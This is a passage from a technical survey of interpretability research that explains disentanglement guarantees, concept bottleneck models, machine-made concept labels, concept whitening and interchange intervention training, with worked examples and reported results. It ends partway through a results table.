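Given unlimited pairs, any model that has this structure and reproduces the pairs with the right frequencies is disentangled, meaning each variable is an invertible function of one factor. The last assumption lets the proof narrow groups of factors down to single factors. If some pairs keep colour and size fixed while others keep colour and brightness fixed, colour is the only factor fixed in both, so it gets its own variable.

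Locatello and colleagues also designed a practical method, the adaptive group VAE, which estimates for each pair how many factors changed:

1. The encoder outputs a distribution for every variable in each of the two pictures.
2. For variable $i$, the method computes $\delta_i$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.
3. If $\delta_i$ is below $\tau = \tfrac12(\max_i \delta_i + \min_i \delta_i)$, the method treats the variable as shared and replaces both distributions with an average.
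4. The decoder rebuilds both pictures, and training continues as in a beta-VAE.

After averaging, a shared variable has the same value for both pictures, so only the other variables can encode differences between them. Estimating $k$ this way makes the method usable on more data, but the theorem no longer strictly applies.

On five datasets, Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 trained without supervision. The adaptive models were clearly better disentangled, and were competitive even with the best unsupervised models chosen using full labels. Models with lower reconstruction error on pairs also tended to be better disentangled, so the researchers could choose a model without labels. Results were better when fewer factors changed within a pair. Older methods, which need to know which factors a pair shares, usually did better than the adaptive models when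 this information was complete, but got worse when it covered only one of several changes.

The models that reconstructed the pairs well were also more useful. For instance, when the researchers trained a classifier on objects of one colour and tested it on other colours, accuracy tended to be higher with better disentanglement. This is stronger evidence of a practical benefit than the 2019 study found.

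One of the five datasets, MPI3D, consists of photographs of a real robot arm. But the researchers made all the pairs by choosing factor values and looking up the matching pictures, so the study doesn't show how well the method works on ordinary video.

### Is a label for one factor enough?

Often someone cares about only one or two factors and can supply information about those. Whether this separates them from the rest depends on what separation means. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, divide it into two properties:

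- A variable is **consistent** with colour if fixing it also fixes the colour, whatever the other variables do.
- A variable is **restricted** to colour if changing it alone changes nothing except the colour.

A variable disentangles colour if it has both properties. Formally, the variables $z_I$ are consistent with the factors in a set $I$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|e^*_I\big(g(z_I, z_{\setminus I})\big) - e^*_I\big(g(z_I, z'_{\setminus I})\big)\big\|^2 = 0,$$

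where $g$ turns variables into pictures, $e^*_I$ measures the true factors in $I$, and $z_{\setminus I}$ and $z'_{\setminus I}$ are two random draws of all the other variables. For restrictiveness, the draws vary $z_I$ instead, and the measurement covers the factors outside $I$.

One of the codes from the discussion of total correlation shows the difference. Colour and size are each +1 or −1, the first variable is colour, and the second is colour × size. Fixing the first variable fixes the colour, so it is consistent with colour. But it isn't restricted to colour, because changing it while the second variable stays fixed also changes the size. The second variable is restricted to size, since changing it alone changes only the size, but it isn't consistent with size, because its value doesn't reveal the size unless one also knows the colour.

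Someone needs consistency to read a ball's colour from a variable, and restrictiveness to change the colour by setting that variable without changing anything else.

Shu and colleagues proved that supervising a single factor with labels, pairs that share the factor's value, or rankings guarantees consistency but not restrictiveness. In the example, the first variable agrees with every colour label, so no number of colour labels would rule out this code. Pairs in which only colour changes guarantee restrictiveness but not consistency. These guarantees assume that the trained model reproduces the pictures and the extra information with exactly the right frequencies.

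Partial guarantees can be combined. Consistency for every factor implies full disentanglement, and so does restrictiveness for every factor. If one dataset has pairs in which colour and size change, and another has pairs in which size and brightness change, training on both guarantees restrictiveness for size, the factor they have in common.

A ranking also has the advantage of setting the variable's direction, which neither kind of pair does. A variable that reproduces every size comparison between balls must rise whenever size does, and Marconato and colleagues require this monotone relation before a person can transfer a name to a variable.

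To test the theory, Shu and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks, which learn to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The networks had consistently high disentanglement scores on five datasets when given shared-factor pairs, changed-factor pairs or rankings for every factor. The team also trained 864 models on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn objects in coloured rooms, with supervision targeting only one property of one factor. Models that scored high on one property usually scored high on the other too.

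The supervision can't explain this correlation, so Shu and colleagues attribute it to the inductive bias of the models. They suspect the correlation has led researchers to believe that labels for one factor are enough to disentangle that factor. The correlation isn't perfect. Among models from the earlier unsupervised studies, they found one that was consistent but not restricted for object colour, and another that was restricted but not consistent.

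### Time, class and interventions

Many datasets already record when or where each example came from, or which class it belongs to. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that such an auxiliary variable $u$ can make the factors identifiable. Their identifiable VAE replaces the fixed prior $p(z)$ with

$$p(z|u) = \prod_i p_i(z_i|u).$$

The factors are still independent for any given $u$, but their distributions change with $u$.

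Suppose that several factories make balls, and that colour and size follow independent bell curves in each factory. If colour and size have equal spread in one factory, plotting them against each other gives a round cloud. The cloud looks the same after any rotation, so a code that mixes colour and size by rotating them also fits this factory. Another factory makes balls of very different sizes but nearly the same colour, so its cloud is long and thin. After a 45-degree rotation, the coordinates of that cloud are no longer independent, so the rotated code does not fit the second factory.

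The theorem requires that different factor values give different pictures (apart from noise) and that the factor distributions come from the exponential family, a broad class that includes bell curves. With $n$ factors and $k$ adjustable quantities per distribution, $u$ must take at least $nk+1$ values that change the distributions in sufficiently different ways. Two factors whose average and spread both vary therefore require at least five factories. If these conditions and some smoothness conditions hold, the factors are identifiable up to their order and a separate transformation of each one.

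However, no number of factories can separate the factors if the factories differ only in the average colour and size of their balls and the spreads are the same everywhere. Rotating all the clouds together then gives data of the same kind, so the factors remain mixed.

In a test with five artificial signals and 40 time segments, the identifiable VAE's variables had a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true signals, while a standard VAE, a beta-VAE and a beta-TCVAE failed to recover them. The researchers also claimed in the published paper that the theorem covers discrete observations, but they later found an error in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim. The withdrawal matters for language models because text is discrete.

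Even with an auxiliary variable, the theorem doesn't allow one factor to cause another, as when larger balls spend longer in the dye and come out redder. Causal representation learning deals with problems of this kind. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations. Its strongest tool is the intervention. For example, repainting the balls at random stops size from affecting colour but leaves the sizes unchanged, so comparing pictures from before and after helps separate the two factors.

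Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that one intervention on each latent variable is enough when the causal relations and the map to the observations are both linear. If any variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit the data equally well. The number of interventions needed therefore grows with the number of latent variables, and researchers must be able to carry them out. This is sometimes possible in biology, where they can switch off individual genes. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies causal representation learning to this setting.

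### Recovering only the concepts someone wants

A language model may have thousands of latent variables, but a person may care about only five concepts. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, therefore do not try to recover every latent variable. They treat a simple concept as a direction $a$ in the space of latent variables. If an example has latent vector $z$, the concept's value for that example is $\langle a, z\rangle$, the position of $z$ along that direction. All examples with the same value lie on a flat slice of the space.

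Their supervision consists of one general dataset and several filtered ones, such as balls that are all close to one shade of red. The filter can be imprecise, with bell-curve noise, and can act on several concepts at once. The proof compares how likely an example is in a filtered dataset $e$ and in the general one:

$$\log p^e(z) - \log p(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(-\tfrac12 M_{ei}\langle a_i,z\rangle^2 + B_{ei}\langle a_i,z\rangle\right) + c_e.$$

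The numbers $M_{ei}$ and $B_{ei}$ describe which concepts the filter uses and at what values, and $c_e$ is a constant. The right-hand side depends on $z$ only through the $n$ concepts. The general distribution $p(z)$ cancels out, so it can have almost any form, and the concepts can be correlated.

Rajendran and colleagues proved that $n+2$ sufficiently varied datasets are typically enough to recover the values of $n$ concepts, up to order, scale and a shift. For colour and size, four datasets are enough: all the balls, balls near one colour, balls near one size, and balls near another colour and another size. The learner doesn't need to know which concepts were used to filter each dataset. With 1,000 latent variables and five concepts, seven datasets are enough, whereas earlier results in causal representation learning would need about 1,000. The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the latent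 space.

In synthetic tests with two to four concepts and up to eight latent variables, the recovered values had a mean correlation of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. Joshi and colleagues found that strongly correlated factors can inflate this score, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

### Beyond synthetic pictures

Nobody can fully check these guarantees on natural data, because nobody has the complete list of true factors, so researchers have had to use indirect checks. Khemakhem and colleagues applied their method to brain scans and compared the connections it found between regions with known anatomy. Two of the connections were anatomically impossible as direct links, but both could be indirect effects. This is reasonable support for the method, though it doesn't show that each variable matches one true factor.

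Rajendran and colleagues tried their ideas on LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They modified an existing technique that adds a vector to the model's internal states to make its answers more truthful. Their version raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the existing technique. It also disturbed the model's other predictions more than the existing technique did. The researchers assumed that LLaMA represents truthfulness as a direction, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

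A bolder claim is that language models recover human concepts without any extra supervision, simply by learning to predict the next token. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, suppose that hidden discrete concepts $c$, such as topic or sentiment, generate both a text $x$ and its next token. A language model turns its final internal state $f(x)$ into probabilities for the next token, and the logarithms of these probabilities are linear in $f(x)$ apart from a shared constant. Using Bayes' rule, Liu and colleagues rewrite the true log-probabilities in terms of the concepts and set the two expressions equal. They conclude that

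$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c=c_i|x)\big]_i + b,$$

where $c_i$ runs over all possible combinations of concept values.

The approximation holds if the text and its next token almost determine the concepts, the vectors for different tokens are varied enough, and further conditions limit how much individual tokens shift the concepts' probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the model predicts perfectly. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theorem for Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models.

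But the matrix $A$ can mix all the concepts, so the theorem allows the kind of entanglement that disentanglement methods try to remove. Even someone who knows $A$ generally can't undo the mixture, because twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, far more than the few thousand numbers in a typical internal state. The result helps explain why linear probes often succeed on language models. However, a probe needs labels to find its direction, and Liu and colleagues propose supervised probes as the standard for judging sparse autoencoders.

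The sparse shift autoencoder, which Joshi and three co-authors introduced in 2025, applies the idea of pairs to a language model's internal states. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it provably recovers the concepts that vary in the data, up to order and scale. The paper adds that the practical value of such guarantees depends on whether their assumptions hold when people use the model, and whether the remaining ambiguity is acceptable for the task.

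### Separated variables still need names

If a method is guaranteed to recover the factors only up to order and scale, we still don't know which variable is colour and which is size. More unlabelled pairs or more factories wouldn't help, because the guarantee holds equally well for every order and scale. Labels and rankings avoid this problem because whoever supplies them has a particular factor in mind. With the other methods, someone still has to find the variable for each concept and work out how its values correspond to the concept's values.

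In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) study how many labels this second task needs. They assume an earlier method has separated the factors perfectly and each human concept corresponds to one factor. For each concept, they fit a regression that predicts its labels from all the variables, with a penalty (the group lasso) that favours using few of them. They then match concepts to variables one-to-one, choosing the matching that has the largest total weight.

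The number of labels that guarantees a correct matching grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, so naming many variables isn't much harder than naming a few. The proof requires correlations between the variables to be below about 0.07, but in experiments the method also worked with much stronger correlations.

The number of labels needed to name the factors correctly depended heavily on how well the factors had been separated. On an artificial dataset with ten causal variables, Fokkema and colleagues separated the factors with two different methods, then named the results with their linear estimator. For the method that separated the factors well, the estimator misnamed 3% of the variables with 10 labelled examples and none with 20. For the other method, it misnamed 41% with 20 labelled examples, 20% with 100, and 2% with 1,000.

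A correct name also doesn't guarantee accurate values. With one separation method, 1,000 labels were enough to name every variable correctly on computer-drawn pictures of objects with varying position, rotation and lighting. But the linear fit explained only 43% of the variation in the true factors, and a neural network with 10,000 labels explained 65%.

All of this assumes that the concept someone wants is one of the separated factors. In the heated resistor example, a method might correctly recover temperature and current, but someone who wanted the resistance would find no single variable to name, because resistance depends on both. Fokkema and colleagues extend their method to concepts that depend on a group of variables, but a person still has to choose the concepts and label examples of them.

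## How are networks made to predict through named concepts?

Most of the methods above separate a network's variables first and leave someone to name them afterwards. Concept bottleneck models instead start with a set of named concepts, predict them, and compute their output from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and current form. By 2009 other researchers had already built systems that recognised faces and animals through named attributes, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate.

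### Two maps and two losses

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, $g$, maps the input $x$ to $k$ numbers, one for each concept. The second, $f$, maps those $k$ numbers to the output:

$$\hat y = f(g(x)).$$

In the ball example, $g$ would compute colour and size from the picture, and $f$ would decide from those two numbers whether the ball fits through the hole. Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to $k$ units and adding a loss that penalises each unit for differing from the labels for one concept. The trained model doesn't need concept labels, because it predicts the concepts itself.

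Training therefore involves two losses: $L_C$ for errors in the concepts and $L_Y$ for errors in the output. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- **Independent training** fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to predict the output from the true concept labels. The two parts only meet when someone uses the model.
- **Sequential training** fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to $g$'s predictions, including its mistakes.
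- **Joint training** fits both parts at once by minimising $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter.

Suppose $g$ tends to overestimate the size of red balls. With sequential training, $f$ can learn to correct for this, while an independently trained $f$ uses the predicted sizes as if they were accurate. But when a person replaces the predicted sizes with true ones, the independently trained $f$ has the advantage, because it was trained on true sizes.

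Joint training also lets the output loss change the concept variables. If a slightly distorted size variable leads to better answers about the hole, $g$ can learn the distorted version. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose variables need not match any concept. A small $\lambda$ therefore tends to favour accurate outputs over variables that match their concepts, and it can encourage leakage, in which a variable carries information beyond its concept.

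### Bird species and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was to identify a bird's species from a photograph, with 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The second was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 using a knee X-ray, with 36,369 data points and 10 concepts that radiologists use for this, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

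On the birds, the jointly trained model identified 80.1% of the species correctly, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. Independent and sequential training both reached about 76%. On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase the error. The root mean square error was 0.418 for sequential and joint training and 0.435 for independent training, compared with 0.441 for the ordinary network. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the X-ray data to match the ordinary network.

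The bottleneck models also predicted the concepts accurately. They got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong, while linear probes on the ordinary network got about 9% wrong. So the concepts were easier to read from a network trained on them than from one probed for them afterwards.

In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background during training, then swapped the backgrounds at test time. The ordinary network's error rose to 63%, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wings" appeared against many backgrounds, which made $g$ less likely to rely on any of them. Koh and colleagues warn that this benefit depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and testing.

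Single crowdworkers who weren't bird experts had labelled the bird photographs, and they often disagreed about similar colours. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow counted as having black wings. This removes a lot of noise, but it also gives all birds of a species the same 112 labels, even though males, females and young birds can differ. It also makes the task easier in one respect, because the full set of labels practically identifies the species.

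### Correcting a concept

The design is attractive mainly because a person who spots a wrong concept value can replace it, and $f$ then computes a new output. Suppose a model has to distinguish a bird species with a yellow breast from one with a white breast. It represents each concept by a logit, a number that is 0 when the concept's probability is 0.5 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

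1. For a badly lit photograph of the yellow-breasted species, $g$ gives "yellow breast" a logit of −0.8 (a probability of 0.31) and "striped wings" a logit of 1.2 (0.77).
2. The output part computes $1.5\times(-0.8) + 0.5\times1.2 = -0.6$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.35 for the yellow-breasted species. The model picks the other one.
3. A person looks at the photograph and marks the breast as yellow. A probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite logit, so Koh and colleagues use the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data, or the 5th percentile if the concept is absent. Suppose the 95th percentile is 2.4.
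4. The output part now computes $1.5\times2.4 + 0.5\times1.2 = 4.2$, a probability of about 0.985, and the model picks the right species.

Koh and colleagues simulated the person by copying the true labels from the dataset. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the birds, though a large gain required correcting several groups of related concepts. The bird result is optimistic because the corrections came from the species-wide labels and contained no human mistakes.

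On both tasks, corrections helped independently trained models the most. A joint model for X-rays with $\lambda = 0.01$ got slightly worse when true values replaced its concept predictions, because its variables no longer matched the concepts well. Making $f$ linear also reduced the benefit on the X-rays, even though concept and output accuracy were similar before correction. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why. Good accuracy on both concepts and outputs is therefore not enough to predict whether corrections will help.

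A correction changes a value inside the model but doesn't test cause and effect in the world. For instance, correcting the swelling variable could improve a model's prediction of arthritis even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

### When the list of concepts is too short

A bottleneck can only be as accurate as its concepts allow. If the only named concept were colour, no choice of $f$ could predict whether a ball fits through the hole. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives a less extreme example, using photographs of celebrities. Eight yes-or-no attributes define 256 classes, but the model receives labels for only six of the attributes. Knowing all six still leaves four possible classes.

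Their artificial datasets show two further ways to lose accuracy. In one, the concepts are the signs of some hidden numbers, and the task is to tell whether two of these numbers have a positive sum. The signs determine the answer only when they agree, so a model that passes on yes-or-no values reached 78%. A model that passes on probabilities reached 98%, presumably because a probability near 1 also indicates that the number is large. This extra information is leakage, and it accounts for nearly all of the improvement here. In the other dataset, the output is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts are sufficient, but $f$ was linear and no linear function can compute this, so accuracy stayed near 51%.

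Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' solution is to represent each concept by a vector, called an embedding. For each concept $i$ the network computes two vectors from the input, $c_i^+$ for "present" and $c_i^-$ for "absent", and a probability $p_i$ that the concept is present. The output part receives the mixture

$$c_i = p_i\,c_i^+ + (1-p_i)\,c_i^-.$$

If $c_i^+ = (2, 1)$, $c_i^- = (-1, 3)$ and $p_i = 0.1$, the mixture is $(-0.7, 2.8)$. If a person marks the concept as present, $p_i$ becomes 1 and the mixture becomes $(2, 1)$. During training, the method randomly replaces a quarter of the predicted probabilities with true labels, so that the output part learns to respond to such changes.

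With all 112 bird concepts, the embedding model reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for an ordinary network and 67.1% for a bottleneck with yes-or-no values. On the celebrity task, it reached 30.6%, compared with 26.8% for the ordinary network and 24.2% for the yes-or-no bottleneck. It also responded well to corrections, and a few wrong corrections did little harm.

These gains make the concepts harder to read. A person sees one probability for "white wings", but the output part receives 16 numbers, which can differ between two birds that both have white wings. The vectors for that concept grouped the photographs by species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained a model on 28 of the bird concepts and found that a linear classifier could predict the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy. They present this as a sign of interpretability, but under Marconato and colleagues'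 definition of alignment, a variable that carries information about other concepts is less interpretable. Some of that accuracy could come from ordinary correlations between bird features.

### Adding unnamed channels

A simpler solution is to keep one number per named concept and add some variables without labels. The output part uses both, so the unnamed variables can carry information the named concepts leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared their embeddings with such a hybrid. It reached 30.2% on the celebrity task, nearly as much as the embedding model, but correcting its named concepts had little effect on accuracy. On the birds, the hybrid had 1,680 unnamed variables and only 112 named ones, so the output part could predict largely without the named ones.

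Koh and colleagues had anticipated this problem. If an unnamed channel also contains the size of the ball, correcting the variable called "size" leaves the old size in that channel. A person can still read every named concept, but can't tell how much the output depends on them.

Researchers have tried to restrict the unnamed channel instead of removing it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) switches off the whole channel at random during training, which pushes the model to rely on the concepts where they are sufficient. The user can also switch it off after training to get a prediction from the concepts alone. Correcting the concepts still doesn't change the channel's contents.

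In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), they do. The network predicts a joint bell-curve distribution over the logits of the named and unnamed variables, including how they vary together. When a person corrects one named concept, an unnamed variable moves by

$$\Delta r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}\,\Delta c.$$

If the correction raises a concept's logit from −0.8 to 2.4, and the logit has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the unnamed variable, the unnamed variable rises by 1.6. A further loss penalises wrong outputs after all the named concepts have been corrected. Marcou and colleagues tested the method after cutting the bird concepts from 112 to 22 and the concepts in an animal dataset from 85 to 9. They report that it was more accurate than competing designs and that corrections still worked. The method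 can't help where the named and unnamed variables are statistically independent, and seeing an unnamed variable change still doesn't tell a person what it stands for.

No design has yet solved all of these problems. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, compare ten designs on six criteria, including leakage, response to corrections and robustness to small changes in the input, and none satisfies all six.

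### Letting models write the labels

Labels are the main cost of a bottleneck. The original bird dataset has 312 attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million judgements. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced both the people who choose the concepts and the people who label them:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists important features for recognising each class, things often seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to.
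2. Filters remove names longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, concepts that hardly occur in the data, and concepts too similar to a class name. (Explaining that a picture shows a lemon because it contains "lemon" would be useless.)
3. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, scores how well each concept matches each training picture. The method then fits a layer on top of an existing network so that each unit follows the scores for one concept, and drops the concepts it can't match well.
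4. A final linear layer computes each class from about 25 to 35 concepts.

With 4,505 concepts, this model reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. The ordinary network reached 76.1%, or 74.4% when its final layer had a similar number of connections. Oikarinen and colleagues say theirs was the first concept bottleneck model at this scale, and training took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor.

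Unlike methods that start with a list of named concepts, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) first uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in CLIP's internal states, then matches each feature with a word. It was usually more accurate than earlier label-free models, but users can't specify the concepts in advance.

These methods make concept bottlenecks much easier to build, but they change what a concept label means. In the label-free model, a unit called "striped wings" follows CLIP's score for those words, which may not match what a person would mark as striped.

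### How often are the machine-made labels wrong?

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared machine-made labels with human or known ones on three datasets. It tested CLIP, Grounding DINO (which locates objects that match a description) and a small version of LLaVA (which answers questions about pictures). Each cell gives precision (the share of the model's labels that were right), then recall (the share of the true labels that it found), both averaged.

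| Labelling model | Computer-drawn shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The poor results for the shapes are surprising, since these models surely encountered words for colours and shapes in training. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures were too unlike the training data. Larger models may do better, but the study left them out because of their cost. Still, Grounding DINO's scores ranged from 97% to 18%, so a model that labels one kind of picture well may label another kind badly.

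Errors in the concept labels can greatly reduce the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped bird concept labels at random before training. Flipping 10% of them reduced species accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, and flipping 40% reduced it from 74.3% to 4.0%. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 96.5% to 85.4%, but with 112 concepts that means about 16 wrong concepts per photograph instead of 4.

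Correcting the concepts later can't fully repair this, because $f$ has also learned from bad concept values. In the model trained with 40% flipped labels, replacing every concept with its true value raised accuracy only to 53.1%, well below what the model trained on clean labels reached without any corrections. Random flips are a simplification, though, since a labelling model's mistakes probably follow patterns.

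A model can predict the output well even when its concepts are poor. On the shapes, Debole and colleagues found that the label-free model scored 0.96 out of 1 at detecting a red pill, almost as high as a bottleneck trained on true labels, although its concept predictions were poor. Its variables contained enough information for the task, but their names didn't reliably describe that information. Debole and colleagues suggest that a large enough vocabulary can preserve information about the output even if its concepts are meaningless, so longer concept lists may make the problem harder to detect.

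### What a little human work repairs

Some methods try to limit the damage from wrong labels without collecting new ones. Park and colleagues used a training procedure that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the network's weights, which raised bird accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% when 20% of the labels were wrong. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the usual concept loss with a preference-based one. The resulting models generally predicted concepts more accurately and responded to corrections unless as many as 40% of the labels were flipped.

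People can also use uncertainty estimates to find the concepts that most need checking. Park and colleagues found that most of the loss in accuracy occurred in about 23% of the bird concepts. The model's uncertainty also tended to be high for these concepts, so the researchers recommend correcting the most uncertain ones first.

*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) uses uncertainty to filter the labels before training. Grounding DINO gives a confidence score for each concept it finds, and the method uses a separate set of pictures to choose a cut-off. The method guarantees that three average penalties stay below limits set by the user. The penalties are high when the concepts fit other classes too well, cover too little of the class's concept list, or repeat each other. The model trained on the filtered labels reached 75.5% accuracy on the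 birds, compared with 74.4% for an earlier model that also used Grounding DINO. However, the penalties use similarity scores from image and text encoders, not human judgements, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether a label is correct.

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) addresses correctness directly by replacing the machine-made labels with a small set of human labels, covering 340 examples. It uses an image model only to judge which pictures are alike. A statistical method called a Gaussian process then spreads each label to similar pictures, with less influence on those that are less alike. The method also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, which helps decide which concepts people should label next. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the concepts. F1 combines precision and recall, and is 1 for perfect predictions.

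| Dataset | Best model with machine-made labels | Ordinary bottleneck, 340 human-labelled examples | Gaussian process, 340 human-labelled examples | Ordinary bottleneck, all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn shapes | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The 340 examples were between 0.7% and 7% of the training data. On three of the four datasets, even an ordinary bottleneck trained on these examples predicted concepts more accurately than any model trained on machine-made labels. The exception was the birds, where Grounding DINO's labels were already good. The Gaussian process was more accurate than the ordinary bottleneck on all four datasets, and its predicted probabilities were much closer to how often it was right. With a different image model,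 though, a linear probe trained on a similar number of human labels did about as well on the faces and skin lesions, so much of the improvement there seems to come from the human labels.

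## Can named concepts be fixed inside a network without a bottleneck?

A concept bottleneck model must compute its output from its named concepts, so a short list of them limits its accuracy. Several methods give each concept a fixed place inside a network and leave the rest unconstrained. The network can then keep information that the named concepts don't cover, but it may compute its output without using those concepts.

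### Turning the axes of a layer

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, aligned the axes of one layer of an image network with labelled concepts. Each unit in the layer is an axis, and each picture is a point whose coordinates are the units' values. The method has two steps:

1. Whitening shifts, stretches and mixes the values so that every unit has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two units are correlated.
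2. A rotation then turns the axes so that examples of each concept get high values on an axis of their own.

Whitened values stay uncorrelated after any rotation, so whitening alone can't say which axes to use. The labels settle this. For $k$ concepts, the method looks for perpendicular axes $q_1,\dots,q_k$ of length 1 that maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\in X_j} q_j^\top\psi(x),$$

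where $X_j$ is a set of $n_j$ examples of concept $j$ and $\psi(x)$ is the whitened state for picture $x$. The network trains on its main task as usual, and updates the rotation after every 20 batches. The concept examples can come from a separate dataset, so nobody has to label concepts in the main one.

Chen and colleagues added concept whitening to networks that recognise scenes, with concepts such as "airplane" and "bed". This took one more pass over the training data and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. In an ordinary layer, pictures of two different concepts were on average 0.94 times as similar as pictures of the same concept. Adding a loss for classifying the concepts reduced this ratio only to 0.85, while concept whitening reduced it to 0.35.

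To find out whether the network used an axis, the researchers shuffled that axis's values across the test pictures and measured how much the errors grew. Shuffling "airplane" made the network worse at recognising airfields but hardly affected bedrooms. So the network used this axis, but nothing in the training required it to. Other axes could carry information about airplanes too, because uncorrelated variables can still be dependent, like colour + size and colour − size in the ball example.

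An axis can also represent something simpler than its name suggests. In the second layer, the pictures with the highest "airplane" values mostly showed something white or grey against a blue background. The network can't yet recognise airplanes at that depth, so the axis represents the closest feature available.

### Training on swapped values

Interchange intervention training has an objective that trains the network to use a chosen variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, start from a causal model, which can be a short program that solves the task in human terms. Suppose a network has to add three numbers, and we want certain units to hold the sum of the first two.

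1. Write the program: $S = a + b$, and the output is $S + c$.
2. Choose the units that should hold $S$.
3. Pick two inputs, a base such as (1, 2, 3) and a source such as (4, 5, 7).
4. Run the program on the base, but replace $S = 3$ with the source's value, $S = 9$. The output is $9 + 3 = 12$.
5. Run the network on the source and record the values of the chosen units. Then run it on the base with those values inserted.
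6. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to 12.

Three networks that all add correctly in ordinary runs show what the swap can detect:

- If the network ignores the chosen units, it still outputs 6.
- If the chosen units hold $a + c$ and others hold $b$, it outputs $11 + 2 = 13$.
- If half of $a + b$ passes through the chosen units and half takes another route, it outputs $4.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 9$.

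Training repeats this for many pairs of inputs and minimises

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(C,b,s,V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(N,b,s,\Pi(V))\Big).$$

Here $C$ is the program, $N$ the network, $V$ the variable, $\Pi(V)$ the set of units assigned to $V$, and IntInv the output for base $b$ after inserting the value from source $s$. Geiger and colleagues proved that if this loss is zero for all pairs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. This means a swap in the network always has the same effect as the corresponding swap in the program, so the network has to use the assigned units.

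A unit assigned to one concept may still hold a little information about another. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both true, with one hidden unit assigned to each input. The network answered correctly for all four possible inputs but got 6 of the 32 possible swaps wrong. One training update fixed all six. But in the updated network, each unit still puts a weight of 0.05 on the other unit's input, about a tenth of the weight on its own. A perfect score on swaps only means that any such mixing is too small to change the answer.

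Their first real test used pictures of four handwritten digits in a grid, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should report. They assigned each digit to one quarter of an early layer. Some test pictures had digits in positions where those digits had never appeared during training.

| Training method | Correct answers on test pictures | Correct outputs after swaps |
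|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
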